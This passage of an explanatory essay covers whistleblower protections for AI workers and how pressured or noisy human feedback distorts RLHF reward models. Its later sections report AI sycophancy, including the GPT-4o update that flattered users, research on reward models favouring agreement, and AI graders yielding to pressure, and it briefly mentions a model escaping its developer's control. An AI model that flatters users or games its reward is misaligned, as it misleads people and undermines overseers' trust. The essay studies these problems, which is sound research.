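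Hotlines may let managers fix problems before anyone sues, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The data can't fully separate these explanations. Hotline reports tend to concern matters such as harassment or theft, which an investigator can often settle by finding out what happened. But in the reviewer's case, everyone may agree that the safeguard failed four times and still disagree about the launch. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for AI, because people harmed by a model may never learn which company to sue.

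### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

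A pilot who sends a safety report to NASA puts her name and contact details on a strip attached to it. NASA's analysts can call her with questions while they have the strip. They then stamp it with the date, return it to her and remove identifying details from the report before adding it to the database. The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. NASA states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity, although it does pass on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

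The returned strip is also her proof that she reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She sent the report within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime or accident.
- It did not show that she was unqualified or unfit to fly.
- The FAA had found no violation by her in the previous five years.

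An AI version could help people report honest mistakes. An engineer who discovers that she accidentally trained a model on the answers to a safety test has good reason to keep quiet, but other companies would benefit from hearing how it happened.

A reporting system like the one for pilots would do less for a reviewer who objects to an AI launch. The FAA's promise of leniency for pilots who report their mistakes wouldn't help her, because she hasn't made one, and it doesn't stop an airline from punishing a pilot. She would also be easier to identify, since the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, many of whom fly the same aircraft on the same routes. Suppose five AI companies each have 30 people who test biological safeguards. To an outsider, an unnamed report could come from any of the 150, but the company would recognise its own unreleased model and have only 30 suspects.

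### OpenAI's policy and its rivals'

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers dangers that don't break the law. It applies to employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith concerns that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Examples of these concerns include insufficient safeguards and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes, so the reviewer's objection would qualify.

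OpenAI prefers staff to raise concerns through ordinary discussion first. They can also go to its Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can send questions back without learning who wrote them. OpenAI states that it can't access metadata that would identify the reporter. This prevents tracing by software, but the manager of a small team could still guess who wrote a report.

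OpenAI's follow-up depends on the kind of concern. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and an investigator tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. For a safety concern, Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, without opening a formal investigation. They can take the matter as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee. This would help if senior managers hadn't heard about the four failures, but if they had and decided to launch anyway, Compliance could close the matter without judging whether they were right.

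OpenAI's policy on raising concerns defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used the policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. Examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The company needs some exception of this kind because people who raise concerns can also do bad work. But a manager could disguise a punishment as a poor review, and the policy has no rule about who must prove the real motive.

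OpenAI staff may report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first, so they don't have to identify themselves by asking permission. Leaks to the media count as misconduct, and staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. METR is not a public authority, so the promise about outside reports doesn't clearly cover the kind of communication that Korbak says OpenAI fired him over.

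In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, though other companies had published commitments in broader documents. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, with a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, a point that OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't address. Anthropic's process covered breaches of the policy, so a reviewer who thought the company had followed the policy but that the policy was too lax would have had nothing to report under it.

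Google's code of conduct bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. This wording fits reports of fraud or harassment better than a reviewer's concern that a lawful model is unsafe.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws to target the most powerful AI models. According to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk".

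A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, one at a time, would not meet the definition.

Reporting a violation of the safety rules may be more useful. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a company promises in its plan to run a particular test before every launch and then skips it, an employee can report the violation without proving that anyone was in danger. A company can limit its exposure by promising less, but it must still describe its approach to several topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities.

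SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety reviewers but probably not an engineer on the advertising team who happens to see a hidden test result. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can still report violations of the safety rules under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, but they lack SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

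Companies with revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update anyone who uses it on the investigation every month and share the reports with directors every quarter, but not share a report with a director it accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. The law doesn't require companies to publish their reporting policies.

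If a company fires a covered employee, she has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

Congress could still override the law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal to override state AI laws, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. If Congress removed SB 53's safety rules without replacing them, California's general law would survive, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it.

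### The European rules

The EU whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, the date the Commission gave, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive sets minimum standards, but details vary because member states write it into their own laws.

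The EU Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, volunteers, former workers, job applicants, and people who work under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The retaliation it bans includes ending a freelancer's contract early, refusing to renew a temporary contract, and blacklisting someone across an industry.

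The directive also protects reports of acts that appear lawful but "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. This might cover a report that a company split one dangerous test into ten harmless ones. It would not cover a report about a danger that the EU's rules don't address at all.

A worker can go straight to a regulator without telling her employer first. If she then suffers harm at work, she has to show only that she reported and that the harm followed. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In California, she would also need evidence of a link between the report and the harm.

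Public disclosure qualifies for protection in limited cases. One is when the regulator has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Someone worried about a launch only days away cannot wait that long. She would have to rely on another ground, such as an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", and a court would decide much later whether her belief was reasonable.

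The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI developer report anonymously to the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. The office can ask them questions through an inbox without learning their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office aims to decide within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that only three staff members receive the reports. AIWI advised on the channel but couldn't verify how well the protections work in practice.

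### The proposed federal law

Six US senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page, listed no further action as of June 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

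S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, considers the last category especially important because traditional protections often concern conduct that is already illegal.

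Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill's wording is flawed. A worker may have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was adequate. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase about the company's response. The problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that she is reporting an inadequate response. But the phrase could exclude the first person to notice a danger, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond when she tells her manager.

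Under S. 1792, workers would complain to the Department of Labor through a procedure borrowed from aviation law. Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation of Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint under that law took nearly four years. S. 1792 would let a worker go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days.

A worker who won her case would get her job back, compensation for her losses and twice her lost pay. Gitau and colleagues worry that courts may not count equity she hadn't yet earned as pay. They cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer were out of work for a year, doubling only her cash salary would give her about $557,000, the same as she would have earned by staying. She might also recover the equity as damages, but she couldn't be sure of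 that before she spoke.

### Three people who find the same fault

Suppose a large American AI company has published a promise to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons. It then launches a model in the United States and Europe without running the test. Three people find out: a safety researcher employed in California, a freelance red-teamer who also lives there, and a rater in Nairobi who works for a vendor. Each reports this to a public authority and then loses her work.

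| | Researcher | Freelance red-teamer | Rater in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected | Not protected, unless a court decides that she was really an employee | Not protected |
| EU rules | Can report to the AI Office, but has no EU protection from dismissal | The same, unless EU law governs her contract | Can report to the AI Office, but probably has no EU protection |
| S. 1792, if passed | Covers her, but perhaps not this report | Covers her, but perhaps not this report | Unclear |

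The researcher is in the strongest position. Testing for such risks is her job, and skipping a promised test violates SB 53, so she doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If she had gone to a newspaper instead, SB 53 wouldn't have protected her.

The freelance red-teamer may know just as much, but SB 53 protects employees. California law treats many nominal freelancers as employees, so she could argue that she was one, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered her report. A freelancer in Berlin with a German contract would have a much better case under the EU rules. An evaluator employed by METR would have a different problem, because she works for neither the AI company nor one of its paid contractors. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to cover people like her, who test unreleased models under a written agreement.

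S. 1792 might not help the researcher or the red-teamer in this case. Skipping the test breaks a California law, but the bill covers violations of federal law. They would instead have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger, which is hard when nobody has run the test that would reveal it. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws to the bill.

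The rater has the least protection. The EU directive mentions people who work for suppliers, as she does, but AIWI interprets the protection against retaliation as limited to people whose contracts fall under EU law. When content moderators asked for their data, their employers in Kenya and Nigeria insisted that Kenyan law applied, and a vendor would probably make a similar argument in her case. S. 1792 defines employers broadly enough to include subcontractors, but it doesn't mention work abroad, and American courts usually presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Kenya's Bribery Act protects people who report bribes, but it wouldn't protect a rater who reported a skipped safety test.

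If the company were OpenAI, all three would probably count under its policy as people who provide services to it. But OpenAI generally asks its extended workforce to take misconduct concerns to their own employer first, and its promises don't bind a vendor that decides to stop sending tasks to the rater. A contract requiring vendors to follow the policy would help her more than the policy alone.

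For now, the rater's best protection is anonymity. She could use the AI Office's inbox without giving her name, but she would have to be careful with her evidence. If a screenshot of a task that only five raters had seen reached the vendor, the vendor could narrow its search to those five people.

### Leaks and bad-faith reports

Companies can object that wide protection would encourage people to leak trade secrets, settle grudges or report concerns they don't hold. The risk of leaks depends mostly on who may receive a report. Wilson and colleagues point out that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret even if the method behind the model is. When a worker needs secret material as evidence, US trade-secret law already lets her give it to officials in confidence. Wilson and colleagues add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets, but this offers limited support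 for wide protection because American law has rarely protected people who go public, and more of them might reveal secrets if it did.

This objection applies most strongly to the EU's protection for public disclosure. The directive limits the danger by excusing a breach of secrecy only if the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation. The reviewer could publish that a safeguard failed in 4 of 50 attempts, but she would struggle to show that she also needed to publish the prompts.

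The EU requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and OpenAI's policy doesn't protect them. S. 1792 and SB 53 require the person reporting to have a reasonable belief. All four rules still protect someone who is honestly wrong, which matters because a reviewer with early test results will sometimes be wrong.

A harder case is the employee who reports something true, or at least plausible, because she expects to lose her job. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Suppose a manager decides on 1 March to dismiss a careless engineer on 1 April, and the engineer reports a safety concern on 15 March. The company could rebut the presumption with a written record of the decision from 1 March. Without one, it might have to keep her or pay her compensation. That is a real burden, but companies can reduce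 it by keeping proper records, whereas an employee can do little to prove a motive that her manager never wrote down.

Even honest reports take time to check. If 2,000 employees could use a channel and 5 per cent each filed one report a year, an expert spending ten hours on each of the 100 reports would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. A large AI company could easily hire someone to do that. A small regulator that received reports from every company might not have enough staff to check them all, and would need a way to pick out the urgent ones.

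SB 53 and S. 1792 do not protect public disclosure, which avoids most of the risk of leaks but leaves employees dependent on an authority that can act. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the safety rules, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a launch. The Senate draft that Stan describes would give the federal government that power, though it would also override state AI laws.

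## What distorted feedback does to a trained model

Few false labels lead to a complaint or a report to a regulator. Most are used to train a reward model, which learns to match the raters' labels, whether or not they are true. The damage depends on how many labels are false and, even more, on whether they err in the same direction.

### Random and directional error

Random errors, such as a tired rater misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, are as likely to hurt one answer as the other. Haste causes many of these errors, and flat-rate pay encourages haste, according to the research review *Counting on Consensus* (2026).

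Suppose 80 per cent of raters truly prefer answer A to answer B, but slips reverse one label in five, whichever answer the rater preferred. The share who report preferring A is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. The true gap is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20), or 1.39. The reported gap is ln(0.68 ÷ 0.32), or 0.75, so A still scores higher than B, but by less than it should.

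Collecting more labels would make the 68 per cent estimate more precise but would not move it back to 80. A company that knew the error rate was 20 per cent could calculate the original figure as (0.68 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training formula based on the same principle, and a range of 5 to 20 per cent for most real error rates. The correction is impossible at an error rate of 50 per cent, because the labels then contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

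Directional errors tend to push ratings the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would reject an answer as unsafe, but 40 per cent of those raters approve it to stay out of trouble, perhaps because they are on agreement pay. They make up 24 per cent of all raters, so approval rises from 40 to 64 per cent. The same number of random errors would have done much less harm.

| Errors | Reported approval | Log-odds of approval | Majority verdict |
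|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | Unsafe |
| 24% of labels wrong, at random | 45% | −0.21 | Unsafe |
| 24% of labels wrong, all towards approval | 64% | 0.58 | Safe |

Hiring more raters under the same pressure makes the wrong verdict more likely. A majority of nine raters would approve the answer about 81 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99 per cent of the time. Correcting for random errors also makes the result worse. If the company knew that 24 per cent of labels were wrong and assumed that the errors were random, it would raise its estimate of approval from 64 to 77 per cent.

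### Experiments with faulty labels

Researchers who test reward models against bad labels mostly use random errors, the milder kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of preference pairs at random as a standard protocol.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors and then errors aimed at particular pairs. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Before training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0 to 50 per cent of the pairs. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved with 16 per cent of labels wrong in the smaller model and 33 per cent in the larger one. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the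 gap will halve at 22 per cent.

The usual quality check barely revealed the swapped labels. Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were swapped. The smaller model was still right on more than 61 per cent of pairs when 30 per cent were swapped.

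Wu also tested what happens when a developer uses these reward models to choose answers. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. When half the training labels were wrong, the selected answers were no better than random ones, yet the faulty model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. The wrong labels also made its scores correlate more strongly with answer length.

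Errors did the most damage on close calls. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the 30 per cent with the largest gaps were swapped. Pressure on raters probably also has the most effect on close calls, because on an easy task the honest answer is usually also the safe one.

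*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematic errors in feedback had little effect on reward models' accuracy, while random errors did more harm. The experiment used graded preferences, which record how strongly a person favours an answer. Models trained on clean labels scored 0.84 on a standard benchmark, and those trained on systematically shifted grades scored between 0.81 and 0.85. Accuracy fell to 0.80 when random grades replaced a quarter of the labels, 0.76 when they replaced half, and 0.53, close to guessing, when they replaced them all.

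The likely explanation is that a shift affecting every comparison alike leaves most answers in the same order, just as adding ten points to every score would. When raters approve unsafe answers to stay out of trouble, only the unsafe answers gain, so they can come to rank above the safe ones.

Errors in real preference data are hard to count. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, but people can disagree about two chatbot answers without either person being wrong. Tasks with an official score allow a clearer comparison. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for two sets of simulated robot movements contradicted the official score in 60 and 55 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would contradict it about half the time. The paper treats the contradictions as noise,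 but people may have consistently judged something the score didn't measure, such as how natural the movements looked.

### Raters who favour agreement

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, is the best-studied example of a bias that can pass from raters to a finished model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if a reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones, even light training to raise that score makes the chatbot agree more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average when the log-odds of raters choosing them over correcting answers, averaged over all pairs of the two, are above zero.

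Because the formula averages log-odds rather than votes, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, on three of four such pairs, 60 per cent of raters choose the agreeing answer, which gives log-odds of 0.41 each. On the fourth, the agreeing answer is dangerous and 90 per cent choose the correction, which gives −2.20. The average is −0.25, so corrections score higher overall. If some raters hold back on the fourth pair and only 70 per cent choose the correction, the average becomes 0.09 and training starts to reward agreement, even though most raters still chose the correction on that pair.

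Shapira and colleagues then examined public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from more and more candidates, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because they put the false beliefs into the questions and did not alter any rater's labels, the experiment can't show how much of the gap in scores came from raters and how much from the reward models' inability to identify the correct answer.

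An update to OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o made its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. These users weren't afraid of anyone, but they probably liked hearing that they were right, so their ratings could be candid and still push the model in a bad direction.

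Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because she may believe the mistake in her question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, paid raters who judge strangers' conversations have an advantage over users, provided the raters can say what they think.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions might also bias feedback by changing what raters honestly prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who rate distressing material for long periods come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice.

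They use the Bradley–Terry model to show how a small shift in ratings could grow during training. Suppose 20 per cent of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' scores. In the standard theory, training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12 ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the comforting one now appears 77 per cent of the time and the other 23 per cent.

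Shared working conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 3-point lean stays the same, but the company's estimate of what raters prefer is much less precise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on a finished chatbot:

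- Write 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal.
- Collect at least five answers to each prompt from every model.
- Measure features such as how early an answer offers comfort, and how much comfort it offers compared with advice.
- Check whether the comforting style appears mainly on the distressing prompts. Equal warmth everywhere would suggest that the developer had simply trained for a friendly tone.

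Nobody appears to have carried out the audit yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a pilot on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 but report no results, and they say the pilot would test only whether their measurements work. Even a clear result wouldn't identify the cause, since a company might deliberately make its chatbot comforting towards distressed users. To establish the cause, researchers would need records of what each rater had seen and how her choices changed, or a controlled experiment. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than comparing chatbot answers, so the hypothesis is plausible but unproven.

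Their calculation is more useful than the audit for questions about honesty, because fear of losing work would enter the formula the same way strain does. They also point out that a company can't detect a bias that its raters share by testing its reward model on new labels from the same raters.

### What makes a label valid

Agreement between raters is no better at revealing a shared lean, since agreement pay can raise it while making the labels less honest.

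For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They explain why companies that rely on agreement between raters can end up with bad labels. Agreement is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result. But raters who share a misunderstanding can agree on labels that are not valid, meaning that the labels don't measure what they are supposed to. Harvey and colleagues sort the causes of bad labels into five groups, which need different remedies.

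| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater forgets an instruction to check dates | Retrain her or give her feedback |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines don't define "concise" | Rewrite the guidelines |
| Impossibility | The conversation breaks off before the user's question | Repair or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters differ about whether a joke is offensive | Define more precisely what they should judge |
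| Identity | A chatbot produced a label that should record a human opinion | Remove that annotator's labels |

A label that a rater submits to protect her income doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The instructions may be clear and the answer plainly unsafe. Retraining her wouldn't help because she already knows what she thinks. Asking her to rate the same answer again next month, a check that Harvey and colleagues recommend for other purposes, would probably produce the same false label.

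Their checks of validity are more promising. One tests whether labels reflect something they shouldn't. If a vendor randomly assigns raters to flat pay or agreement pay, and those on agreement pay mark the same answers "unsafe" less often, the labels are partly measuring the pay scheme. Another compares labels with a separate measure of the same thing, such as specialists' judgments. Some researchers told Harvey and colleagues that labels are valid if they can train an accurate model, but this can be circular, because a model that perfectly predicts what frightened raters write will look accurate when tested on those raters' labels.

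### When one missing report matters more than thousands of ratings

Ratings go into an average, so a single false one does little harm. If one rater in 10,000 votes against her real opinion, an answer's share of the vote moves by a hundredth of a percentage point. But if only one red-teamer finds a way around a biological safeguard and leaves it out of her report, the company doesn't learn about the fault.

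False alarms are also much easier to deal with than unreported problems. Engineers can rerun the prompt from a mistaken report and discard the report if the problem doesn't appear, but they have no prompt to rerun when a problem goes unreported.

Hiring several testers helps get faults reported if the testers have separate reasons for keeping quiet. Suppose three testers find the same fault, and each has a 30 per cent chance of not reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If they all respond to the same pressure, such as a manager who has told the team not to delay the launch, that chance could be close to 30 per cent.

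The GPT-4o update shows that a company can receive a warning from testers and still give too much weight to ratings. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and rolled it back three days later, according to FXStreet (2025). Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI said it launched anyway because its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions. It later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the testers' impressions, which he called "vibe checks".

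The testers had spoken up candidly, but their warning was vague, and OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. A report with ten example conversations might have been harder to set aside. The company also had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy in deployment, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the favourable metrics.

### AI graders, rubrics and checkable tasks

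AI graders don't depend on a vendor for income, so nobody can pressure them by threatening to withhold work. Companies can give them rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. They can also train models on tasks a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. If these methods replace most human raters, human candor might seem to matter much less.

For checkable tasks, this is largely right, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on what would please anyone. Shapira and colleagues add that if a reward based on correctness favours sycophantic answers, someone has specified it badly. They see their results as a reason to consider feedback from explicit rules or AI models. But someone still has to notice the mistake and be willing to report it.

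The case for AI graders is more mixed. Wu asked 15 AI models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. In a similar test, Wu secretly switched the answers that 50 people had picked, then asked them to justify their choices. They missed 91 per cent of the switches. Most of the models did far better than the people, though the models could consult a record of the conversation. When Wu openly pressed the models to change their minds, the typical model gave in about 91 per cent of the time. A company can avoid this by not arguing with its graders. The models were also weaker than today's best ones.

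Bias is harder to avoid when an AI grader has learned it from people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o wrote some of the answers used to train Tulu 3 and rated others. If GPT-4o had learned a bias from its own raters, it could have passed it on to Tulu 3, a model those raters never saw.

People still set the standard that AI graders have to meet. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked its automatic results by asking three people to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and AI labelling, human work on the data improved the reward model by 1.1 points when annotators received extra information about each task, and by 3.2 points under the full procedure, which let them use search engines and AI models. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to correct a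 reward model trained on many noisy ones. People also write the rubrics, set the danger thresholds and decide whether to release a model.

As AI graders take over routine rating, companies may rely on fewer human raters, but each rater's judgments will have more influence. If a company uses 500 trusted human labels to calibrate a grader that scores a million answers, there are 2,000 scores for every label. If those labels come from employees who are all worried about the same manager, the labels are distorted, however carefully the employees worked.

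### A direct test

No published study appears to have randomly varied raters' pay, monitoring or anonymity and then tested a model trained on their labels, though several come close.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly varied pay and instructions for 307 people who labelled images. Clear rules improved accuracy by 14 per cent and a bonus for accuracy improved it by 3 per cent, but the researchers didn't train a model on the labels.

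In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) trained models on labels collected with different task layouts and question orders, but kept pay the same. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labelling tweets. Depending on the version, 27 to 34 per cent of labels marked a tweet as hate speech. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions about the same tweets, though their accuracy at recognising offensive language varied only from 77 to 80 per cent. If the design of a form can affect a model, pay plausibly could too.

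Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly varied how they trained people to compare routes in a simple driving game, then learned a reward function from each group's choices. The learned reward functions led to near-perfect play more often after one kind of training than after no special training, while another kind led to comparatively poor results. The paper also cites research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they knew their answers would train an AI system.

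A direct test could combine these designs. A vendor would recruit 1,200 raters who agree in advance to work under any of four sets of conditions, then randomly assign each rater to one set.

| Group | Pay | Screen recording | Who can link labels to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Flat hourly rate | No | The vendor |
| Agreement pay | Same average, but partly for matching other raters | No | The vendor |
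| Monitoring | Flat hourly rate | Yes | The vendor |
| Anonymity | Flat hourly rate | No | Nobody, because separate systems handle labels and payment |

Each group would consist of ten teams of 30 people, and every team would label the same 6,000 pairs of answers, 200 per person. The researchers would plant dangerous advice in some answers. Half of these faults would be obvious, and most people would miss the other half, which would be like the cleaning method that releases a poisonous gas.

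The researchers would train a reward model on each team's labels and use it to train a copy of the same small chatbot. They would mainly measure how often each chatbot gives dangerous advice on new prompts. Specialists paid a flat fee would judge the answers without knowing which team's labels were used to train the chatbot.

Using ten teams per group matters because, with only one model per group, the models could differ simply because of who their raters happened to be. If the rate of dangerous advice typically varies by 4 percentage points between teams in the same group, ten teams per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a little over 5 points between groups. At two minutes per pair and $20 an hour, the raters would cost about $160,000, roughly a third of Lambert's price for a small data contract.

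The main confound is effort. Paying raters for agreement might make them hide unusual opinions but also read more carefully, as a penalty for disagreement seemed to do in the experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen. These two effects could cancel out in the trained model. To separate them, an outside researcher could ask raters in half of the teams which answer they would choose themselves on every tenth pair, and never show the replies to the vendor. Differences between the private answers and the submitted labels would suggest that raters were less candid, and mistakes on the obvious faults would suggest that they were less careful. The other teams would not be asked the private question, in case it changes how people rate.

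Seven hours of work is too little to make anyone depend on a vendor, so newly recruited raters would probably feel less pressure than people who pay their rent with this work. A vendor could get a more realistic answer by running the test on its existing workers over several months, if they trusted the outside researcher to keep their private replies from the vendor.
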